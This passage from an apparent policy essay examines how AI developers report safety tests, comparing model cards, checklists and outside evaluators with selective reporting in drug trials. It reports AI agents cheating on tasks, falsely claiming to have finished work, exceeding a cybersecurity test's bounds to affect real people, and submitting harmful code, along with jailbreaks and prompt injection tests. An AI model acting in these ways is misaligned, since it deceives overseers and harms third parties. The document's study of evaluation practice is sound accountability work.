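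Some criteria lack this protection because they apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a developer must disclose any change it made to an external benchmark's scoring method. A reader who doesn't know about the change won't notice that the disclosure is missing, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that poor compliance of this kind may not affect a report's score.

### How three model reports scored

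Reed and colleagues chose the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most of the tests, two analysts independently compared the text with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were hardly neutral about their value.

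The count is 23 criteria instead of 28 because alternatives, such as human and automated grading, share a line. Some criteria did not apply to every test.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Subset of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
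| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions, and a benchmark on weapons of mass destruction (its joint best results) | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of those were fully satisfied. The developers could therefore have improved their reports a good deal just by copying each other. On a virology benchmark that all three used in some form, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. OpenAI used an easier answer format than the benchmark's designers later recommended.

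None of the reports satisfied the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Sample questions matter most for private tests. For instance, Anthropic reported a score on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether these required recalling facts or planning an attack. If developers worried about revealing something dangerous, they could have published one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI had done in earlier work.

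The Gemini report shows how omitting expert scores can change a reader's impression of a model. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so the results looked like steady progress. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. One of the comparisons favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Even so, most readers would judge the risk differently if they knew that the model was about as good as an expert, not just somewhat better than the last Gemini. Nothing in the study suggests that Google DeepMind left out the expert scores on purpose, but a checklist would catch the omission in either case.

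The study shows that trained readers can apply the checklist to real reports and find specific gaps without access to a plan or the model. It covered only three reports from a few months of 2025, so it is weak evidence about current practice, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### Standard forms for other kinds of test

McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to cybersecurity and to AI systems that improve themselves. They also offer preliminary advice on uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but warn that the current criteria are not sufficient for such studies.

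In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary form for any model, which would appear wherever people obtain the model. Its safety section would list each risk the developer tested, with the benchmark, metric and prompting method. They want the form to be quick to fill in, because new models come out rapidly and smaller developers have few resources. They also worry about "compliance washing", in which developers satisfy a rule with incomplete or selectively positive disclosures.

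A form with a safety section can easily invite general answers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't describe any test. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing narrow questions. They ask what qualifications the people who wrote the test questions had and whether anyone independently checked the answers, rather than asking how the developer built the test.

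Evaluation Cards, a separate project despite the similar name, doesn't require developers to fill in forms. Instead, Reuel and colleagues built software that collects published results and puts them into a common format. Each score has a five-level path showing what was measured, which prevents a narrow result from passing for a broad one. In their example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks, is traced to a composite by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then to a benchmark called MATH-500, its advanced questions, and accuracy as the scoring rule. Similarly, if a developer advertised 98% resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), the path could show that the figure covers only single messages in English and counts only the first attempt at each request.

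Their audit covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The two settings most often missing are the limit on response length, absent for 95.6% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path, and the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, absent for 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both developers and outsiders had published results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may have been published but not collected, since the software could easily miss one that a developer mentions in a footnote.

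Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. Much of this single-party reporting came from outsiders rather than the model's developer. The developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases for agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks, and in 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The safety figure may understate how often developers are the only source, because the collection relies on leaderboards, common testing software and community contributions, and so probably contains few of the private tests that take up much of a system card.

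Scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had measured the same thing. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of these differences may be noise. Readers usually can't tell which ones are, because so many settings are missing.

### Results with and without safeguards

Developers can test a model as released, with refusal training and filters, or without some or all of these safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report both sets of results. Tests without safeguards indicate how much harm the model could do if somebody bypassed the safeguards, retrained the model to remove them or stole an unprotected copy, while tests with them indicate how well they work. Most of the major developers' reports that Bowen and colleagues examined gave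 only one of the two.

Which safeguards are on during a test can change the result a great deal. In the invented test in the previous section, the attacker succeeded about four times as often with the filters off. A developer that published only the figure with all safeguards on would hide how much the result depended on the filters.

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tried the idea on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone with bad intentions and counted how often each model complied. Two of the models knew about the same amount, but one complied with half of the dangerous requests and the other with fewer than 15%. A reader with only the knowledge scores would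 have missed this difference. The compliance rates alone would have grouped the safer model with two less knowledgeable ones, without showing how much more harm it could do if its safeguards failed.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs for calling a model risky were arbitrary, but the argument for reporting both figures doesn't depend on those cut-offs. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages a model's abilities. A developer therefore cannot assume that the version without safeguards gives the worst case, which is another reason to report both figures.

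### Tests that never reach the report

Standard forms do little to control which results a report emphasizes. Hopewell and colleagues cite several studies that found trial abstracts with claims missing from the full article or inconsistent with it, and CONSORT has an item on abstracts for this reason. STREAM has no criterion for the summary at the front of a model report, even though many people will read only that part.

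The larger problem is that a checklist covers only the tests in the report. STREAM scores each reported test separately, so a developer could raise its average by deleting the test it described worst. It could also run ten tests, describe the three most reassuring ones perfectly and leave out the rest. Dhar and colleagues openly accept this limitation, since their form covers whatever evaluations the developer reports and doesn't require completeness. STREAM goes slightly further. For full credit, the developer must mention other important evidence behind its conclusion, although the developer decides what was important. The sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues includes internal tests whose details are too sensitive to publish.

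CONSORT has less trouble with omitted outcomes because the authors must also say where readers can find the registry entry and the protocol, which list what the team planned to measure. The nearest substitute for an unregistered safety test is a list of every evaluation that the developer ran, including the ones it does not report. Here is part of an invented list for one release:

| Test | What the developer ran | Where the result is |
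|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in single messages | Release version, one run | In the report |
| Harmful requests in long conversations | Release version, three runs | In the report, all three runs |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Snapshot five weeks older than the release, one run | In the report, with the date of the snapshot |
| Planning a biological attack | Release version, one run | With a government AI institute, because the details are sensitive |
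| Hidden instructions in web pages | Release version, two runs | Only here: the attack succeeded in 18% and 22% of attempts, but staff distrust the grader |
| False claims of having finished a task | Release version, stopped after 60 of 300 tasks | Only here: 21 false claims in 60 tasks, but staff found the tasks unrealistic |

The developer could satisfy every item on a checklist for the first three tests, and readers would still not know that the model had made false claims in 35% of the tasks in another test. The developer's reason for stopping that test may be good, but with the list, readers can at least ask why staff noticed the unrealistic tasks only after a fifth of the test, and whether they looked as hard for faults in the tests that went well.

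A developer may test hundreds of snapshots during training, so a list of every run would be too long to be useful. A workable rule might require developers to report every safety test that produced a score for the release version or for any snapshot after a fixed date, with repeated runs of the same test grouped under one entry. The rule would have to include pilots and abandoned runs, or developers could use those labels to leave out results they disliked. Sensitive tests could be listed under a general name. Most of the work would be clerical, because the developer would already have run the tests.

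A developer could generate the list from the logs of its testing software, which would include runs that everyone had forgotten. Staff should not compile it from memory, given how many of the Danish investigators wrongly denied having omitted any outcomes. Readers cannot see the logs, so someone who can would have to confirm that the list is complete.

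## The case for having outsiders measure and publish

Even a list drawn from testing logs is only as complete and accurate as the logs, which the developer keeps. Critics who want outsiders to run the tests, or at least to see all the results, conclude that better reporting forms will never be enough, because the company that gains from a figure still decides whether to publish it. Today very few results are reported by anyone besides the developer, so there is usually no other figure to check the developer's against.

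### What the drug regulator had on file

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared what medical journals reported about 74 trials with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive instead | No article |
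|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. The articles overstated the average effect by 32%. All 12 drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, so the articles exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the missing trials or the journals had turned them down.

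The FDA knew about the missing trials because a company had to register a trial with it before using the results in an application. It also had the original protocol, which named the primary outcome, and the raw data, which its statisticians reanalysed according to that protocol. Readers had only the published articles. The FDA ran none of the trials, which suggests that outsiders can catch a great deal without repeating a test if they have the plan, the full list of tests and the raw results. But most doctors benefited little from what the FDA knew until Turner and colleagues collected its reviews and published a comparison with the articles, about twenty years after the oldest of the drugs went on sale.

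Merck's painkiller Vioxx is a closer parallel to AI safety testing because the missing data concerned harm. Merck's largest early trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen. The article on the trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000, reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. The FDA had the full count, but the article omitted three more Vioxx patients who had heart attacks during the trial, as the journal's editors disclosed in 2005. The article also did not mention that Merck had stopped counting heart problems a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, where it expected Vioxx to do better.

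The FDA did not see everything, though. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what Merck knew from two other Vioxx trials. In April 2001, the company's internal analysis found a death rate on Vioxx about three times the rate on placebo. The analysis that Merck sent to the FDA that July left out deaths that occurred well after patients had stopped treatment, and showed a much smaller gap, with 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. An outsider who receives a company's summary instead of its data can be misled by selective reporting, just as readers can.

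### Who can edit or stop an outside result

Evaluators who test models already on sale have the most freedom, because they need little from the developer. The security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website with safety results for 78 models. It writes the benchmarks and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. It says that it tests each new release and publishes every result. For example, it reports that agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and in 18.6% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. However, a tester with only public access cannot see the training process, the developer's logs or a version of the model without safeguards.

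Government institutes get more access, but their results often reach readers through the developer. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it had worked with the US and UK institutes and several private evaluators, and that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. Institutes can also publish in their own name, as the UK AI Security Institute did in August 2026 when it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the bounds of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. If only the developer had written up the test, it could have left that number out.

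Evaluators now also work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access like an employee's and would publish their risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay that pushes a bad result past the release date can help a developer nearly as much as a redaction.

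The terms of METR's work varied considerably between jobs in 2026. In June, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) evaluated one of Anthropic's own assessments on METR's behalf. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

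| METR's publication | The developer's power over the text | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it | The approval requirement and a non-disclosure agreement |
| Four-company risk report | The companies could have information redacted | No redaction mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes one |
| Review of the misalignment section | Anthropic could veto it or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
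| Assessment of research acceleration | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

For the acceleration study, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers did not get most of the evidence, because Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but readers can't check it. A right to redact anything non-public is also broad, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. METR's staff had started in August, two months before Anthropic announced the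 new arrangement, so the study may have been done under older terms.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a valuable protection because readers can at least tell when a developer has removed something.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

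Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good test of what outside reviewers add, because METR read a fuller version than the public did. One section covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for this risk had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the less pervasive kinds.

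Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their disagreement about why the risk was low matters because safety that comes from training may carry over to the next model, while safety that comes from weak capabilities will not last as models improve.

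The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade it. But the omission made the monitoring look better than it was, and nobody with only the public version could have discovered this.

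METR found something similar in another section of the same report, on the risk that AI will take over AI research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording was accurate, but it steered readers away from this more important possibility. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's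 early warning threshold.

Outside review can also change what a developer writes. METR (2026) found in May that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for them.

The misalignment review was a limited check on the figures. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on the internal report, so they could not see any result that Anthropic's staff had left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. It did not, but a veto creates its own form of selective reporting, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows. Anthropic has now dropped the veto for METR's embedded staff, which is a substantial improvement.

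### What evaluators should disclose about themselves

A reader who is asked to trust an evaluator needs to know who paid it and what it could see. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a template for this, which developers could also add to their own model reports. It covers six matters:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will go out of date
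- how they evaluated it and what the scores mean
- what access they had, whether safeguards were on, and how much time, computing power and money they had
- how the developer or someone else chose them, and who paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they disclosed each matter, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. Because only disclosure counted, a report could score 2 for stating that nobody had reviewed it. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and payment.

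Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or the UK institute, and all seven scored zero on selection and payment. Only three reports scored above zero there, and all three were by developers. Across the whole template, the outside reports averaged about 1.0 and the developers' about 0.8, so outsiders were only slightly more open than developers about the circumstances of their tests. METR's notes on redactions and approval clearly improve on this.

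*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession modelled partly on financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Auditors would define the metrics instead of just confirming figures the company had selected. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

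Each audit would also carry one of four assurance levels. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The public might see only a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would see everything. Findings would expire once the model or its safeguards changed enough to undermine them. Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably gain from a requirement to hire auditors. The proposal would have auditors declare this kind of interest, though it is no reason to reject the proposal.

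### Outsiders' own choices and interests

An independent evaluator still has to choose metrics, and the choice can change how safe a model looks. For attacks on chemical and biological safeguards, Gray Swan's tracker shows the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chemical figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once about 13% of the time against Astra and 44% against Neon.

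Coverage is uneven too. The two misuse benchmarks include 54 models each, while the one for cheating agents includes 20. Astra has 16 results and Neon, which came out a day later, has eight. Gray Swan may simply not have run the missing tests yet. A promise to publish every result does not determine which tests a company will run, so a dated schedule of planned tests would be as useful from Gray Swan as from a developer. Gray Swan also has something to sell. Its changelog lists results for a Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name the company has used for its own hardened models.

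An evaluator's funding is a bigger worry when it comes from the developer. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of its coding product, Claude Code. Yet Anthropic said in its own October statement that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better but notes that neither exists yet. That is a fair excuse for starting this way, but readers should give less weight to a favourable finding from Accenture than to the same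 finding from an evaluator with no such ties.

METR is in a stronger position. It took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, although it accepted free use of the models. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Gyges (2026) nevertheless concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

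The point about authority seems to me the most serious, and no amount of integrity at METR can fix it.

An evaluator that may lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it never does so consciously. METR's reviews of the August report are evidence that METR will still criticise Anthropic in public, but only a law or a contract that the developer cannot cancel would remove this pressure.

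Outsiders may also test a different configuration from the one people use. The UK institute ran Mythos 5 with internet access and without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. OpenAI (2026) notes that safeguards are also deliberately lowered for some outside tests of its models. Evaluators and developers should both report the safeguard setting beside each result. The company may also stop serving the version that the evaluator tested.

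An evaluator who queries a private model through the developer's interface normally reveals the prompts, and the developer could then train on them, which would compromise the test. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, while Google kept its assets hidden from the testers. The pilot relied on special hardware and limited redactions of the code. The testers could not verify everything and still had to trust Google for part of the process.

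Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to relying on evaluators. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot challenge their reasoning or use it to develop better standards. This is a strong argument against accepting an evaluator's approval in place of published figures. Most safety metrics, such as a refusal rate or an attack success rate, reveal little that a competitor or criminal could use, so evaluators can publish them in full and ask readers to trust them only where the evidence is dangerous or truly confidential.

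## The case for leaving developers discretion over what they report

If methods for measuring AI risk are still unsettled, it may be too early to write the current ones into rules. Defenders of discretion would rather leave developers free to drop tests that no longer work and to investigate problems nobody predicted.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. In its 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its standard set of harmful requests "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. It said it would soon stop publishing the set and introduced a harder one based on real conversations. OpenAI repeated this reason in its card for GPT-5.6. By the time of Astra, it had also retired two tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), again because recent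 models had saturated them.

Anthropic has a different reason for planning to retire a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening at gene synthesis companies. It doubts that a high score means the fragments would work, because the automatic grader may reject some valid designs and pass others that would never produce a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, so Anthropic does not seem to be hiding an alarming result.

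These are good reasons, and a rule that froze the tests would fill model reports with scores near 100%. But the changes also make it harder for readers to compare reports. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi complains that new methods made many of that card's figures incompatible with earlier ones, though he likes the shift towards performance in real use.

The kind of test also affects what readers lose. Dropping a saturated test of dangerous capabilities removes a result that would alarm readers, unlike a saturated refusal test, where the missing score would have flattered the developer. Anthropic disclosed that it did not run its automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It now bases its judgement mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures, many of which it has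 redacted, so readers cannot check that judgement.

In another test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns. It scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk from harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both objections may be fair, but Anthropic knew before running the test that the targets were simulated, and could have stated then what it would conclude from such a score.

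Developers can retire a test and still keep readers informed if they explain why and publish the old and new results together for one release. They sometimes do this already. OpenAI thinks HealthBench, a public test of health advice, can barely distinguish the best models any more, but it still reported every variant. Anthropic updated a virology test and gave two older models' scores on both versions. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, and readers can use both sets of scores to judge for themselves.

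### Problems that nobody planned to look for

In adaptive red-teaming, testers change their attacks on a model as it responds. OpenAI used this method to find new jailbreaks of Astra that nobody could have listed in advance. Some got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against the jailbreaks.

Some of the most informative tests in the Astra card were created in response to earlier models' misbehavior. After models misbehaved while attempting hard hacking problems, OpenAI built a test with a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute built another test after models had attacked real open-source projects. In simulated exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident, Astra took malicious actions, such as submitting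 harmful code, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

A developer that had registered its tests a year earlier would not have included either of these. But a developer that registers its tests can still run unplanned ones, as long as it labels the results exploratory. It can also register the method of attack and leave the prompts open. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar practice. Before the institute starts work on a model, its staff write and approve the methods, the scoring and a draft report. They also set rules for how testers will tune prompts and tools, but leave the final prompts and settings open. Testers tune on separate tasks from those they score. UK AISI does this largely to save time and allow proper review, but a developer could use the same approach to register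 its attackers' tools, budget and stopping rule.

The exploratory label can mislead readers in safety testing. In a drug trial, it warns them not to put too much trust in a surprising benefit. If readers discounted surprising harms in the same way, the label would help the developer. When testers find a jailbreak after ten thousand failed attempts, the failures matter for estimating how often attacks succeed, but they are no reason to doubt that this jailbreak works.

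### Details that would help attackers or spoil a test

Canada's innovation department (ISED) hosts *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a guidance series by an international network of government AI testing bodies. The guidance recommends transparency by default but advises evaluators not to publish dangerous test questions, jailbreak methods or large parts of test sets that developers might use for training. It advises them to describe how they built and checked the data instead, perhaps with synthetic examples. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more information than the public, and a developer may need full details of a flaw to fix it.

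Nearly all of this concerns the design of a test, not its result. ISED still expects evaluators to publish the purpose, method, model version, uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. A developer could use the guidance to justify withholding its jailbreak prompts, but would struggle to use it to justify withholding the success rate.

The worry about training on test questions is an awkward argument for developer discretion, because developers might be the ones training on them. ISED suggests that impartial third parties keep part of each test set private. If a developer wrote the test, keeping it secret may stop other companies from training on the questions, but the developer's own staff already have them.

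For dangerous material, the developer can publish the score and a general description and have a government institute vouch for the rest, as with a sensitive plan. This should work for most tests of biological or cyber capabilities, since developers are already widely known to run them.

Listing every test and withholding only the sensitive results fails when the existence of a test is itself sensitive. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can defeat a safety system used in many power stations, and builds a test to track the problem. Attackers could learn where to look even from an entry that read "power station safety systems, result withheld". A vaguer heading such as "infrastructure" would hide the test only if many other tests shared it. An outside institute could state that it had seen some unlisted tests and accepted the reasons for secrecy, but readers would have to take its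 word for everything else. The developer could publish the result once engineers had fixed the safety system. Nobody can patch a new route to a biological weapon, though, so a test for one might have to stay secret indefinitely. In such cases the developer needs discretion, preferably with at least one outside body that knows what it has withheld.

### A bad test can have a good registration

Some psychologists object to preregistration for reasons unrelated to secrecy. *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi and colleagues, 2020) rejects the claims that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the high rate of false positives when researchers run many tests, and that it nudges researchers to think harder. Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test reveals little when the statistical model poorly matches the theory, and that writing a plan does not give anyone a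 better theory.

In the blog post *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi observe that researchers' preferences influence the choice of question and the design before there is anything to register. They also defend explanations that researchers think of after seeing the results. They consider such an explanation as good as the same one offered beforehand if it has further implications that hold up against other observations.

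The first of these points clearly applies to AI. A developer could register 400 harmful requests so clumsy that any model would refuse them, follow its plan exactly and report an excellent score. Evidence that preregistration improves published results is also mixed. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. It did not find the lower proportion of positive results that the researchers had expected in the preregistered group, although the earlier comparisons that Vaccaro cites did.

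Defenders of preregistration make a more modest claim than the one these critics attack. Lakens (2024), in *New paper*, describes preregistration as a way to let others judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* that preregistration reduces flexibility researchers would otherwise not notice, and that they still need good judgement when they write up the results. On this view, the 400 clumsy requests are a bad test, but registering them is still useful because a critic who can see the plan, or an auditor if the requests are secret, can point out the problem.

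The critics also want openness, but of a different kind. Donkin and Szollosi want researchers to share their experimental conditions and raw data. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretablity and Credibility of Research Findings?*, questions whether the original plan adds anything once researchers have explained their current analysis and opened their materials. That is a reasonable question in psychology, where a sceptic can download the data and try another analysis. A reader of a model report usually can't, because the developer keeps the prompts and responses, often for the security reasons above. Readers therefore need the plan more when the developer can publish less. A developer cannot consistently argue that open materials make a plan unnecessary and that its own materials are too sensitive to open.

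### How trialists defended their changes

Clinical researchers have had to publicly justify their discretion over what they report. The COMPare project sent journals letters about 58 trials whose articles did not report outcomes as planned. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 trial teams. Some teams had good reasons for the discrepancies, and others misunderstood the rules.

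| What the trialists replied | Is it a good reason? |
|---|---|
| Blood samples had broken down, so the data for one measure were incomplete | Yes, for not reporting a full result |
| They split length of hospital stay into survivors and deaths, because a higher death rate in one group would distort the combined figure | Yes, for the change, but the article did not mention it |
| They settled the analysis plan before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment | Partly. The results could not have guided the plan, but readers still need to know about changes made after the trial began |
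| The word limit left no room to report two of the three primary outcomes in full | No. The same article included 16 outcomes that nobody had planned |
| The missing outcomes were not "key secondary endpoints" | No. The rules cover every planned secondary outcome |
| They should have updated the registry to match the article | No. That would have hidden the change |
| The investigators were academics with no vested interests | No. Readers cannot check motives, and people can mislead without meaning to |

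The good reasons in the table explain why a team changed or dropped an outcome, but not why it couldn't tell readers so in a sentence or two. AI developers have even less excuse, since a system card has no word limit.

The last reply comes closest to the case for developer discretion. Goldacre and colleagues read such replies as a demand that researchers be trusted to summarise their own results without oversight. They had written the letters themselves, so they were hardly neutral judges of the answers. They also admit they could not tell honest confusion from attempts to deflect criticism. The other 38 teams are missing from the analysis, mostly because the journals never published the letters about their trials. Still, only eight of the 58 teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and only one trial report was corrected.

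One team complained that the project also flagged researchers who had only left something minor out of a registry entry. This concern is fair, and it applies to AI too. If critics treat every disclosed deviation as misconduct, developers will have a reason to stop disclosing them.

### Whether heavier duties would mean less disclosure

The registry AsPredicted has made a similar argument about scientists. It expects them to register fewer studies if their plans have to become public, Gahner reports in *The paper is the preregistration of the replication*. Registration also takes time, and the PLOS blog Absolutely Maybe notes that there is little evidence on whether it is worth the time outside fields such as clinical trials.

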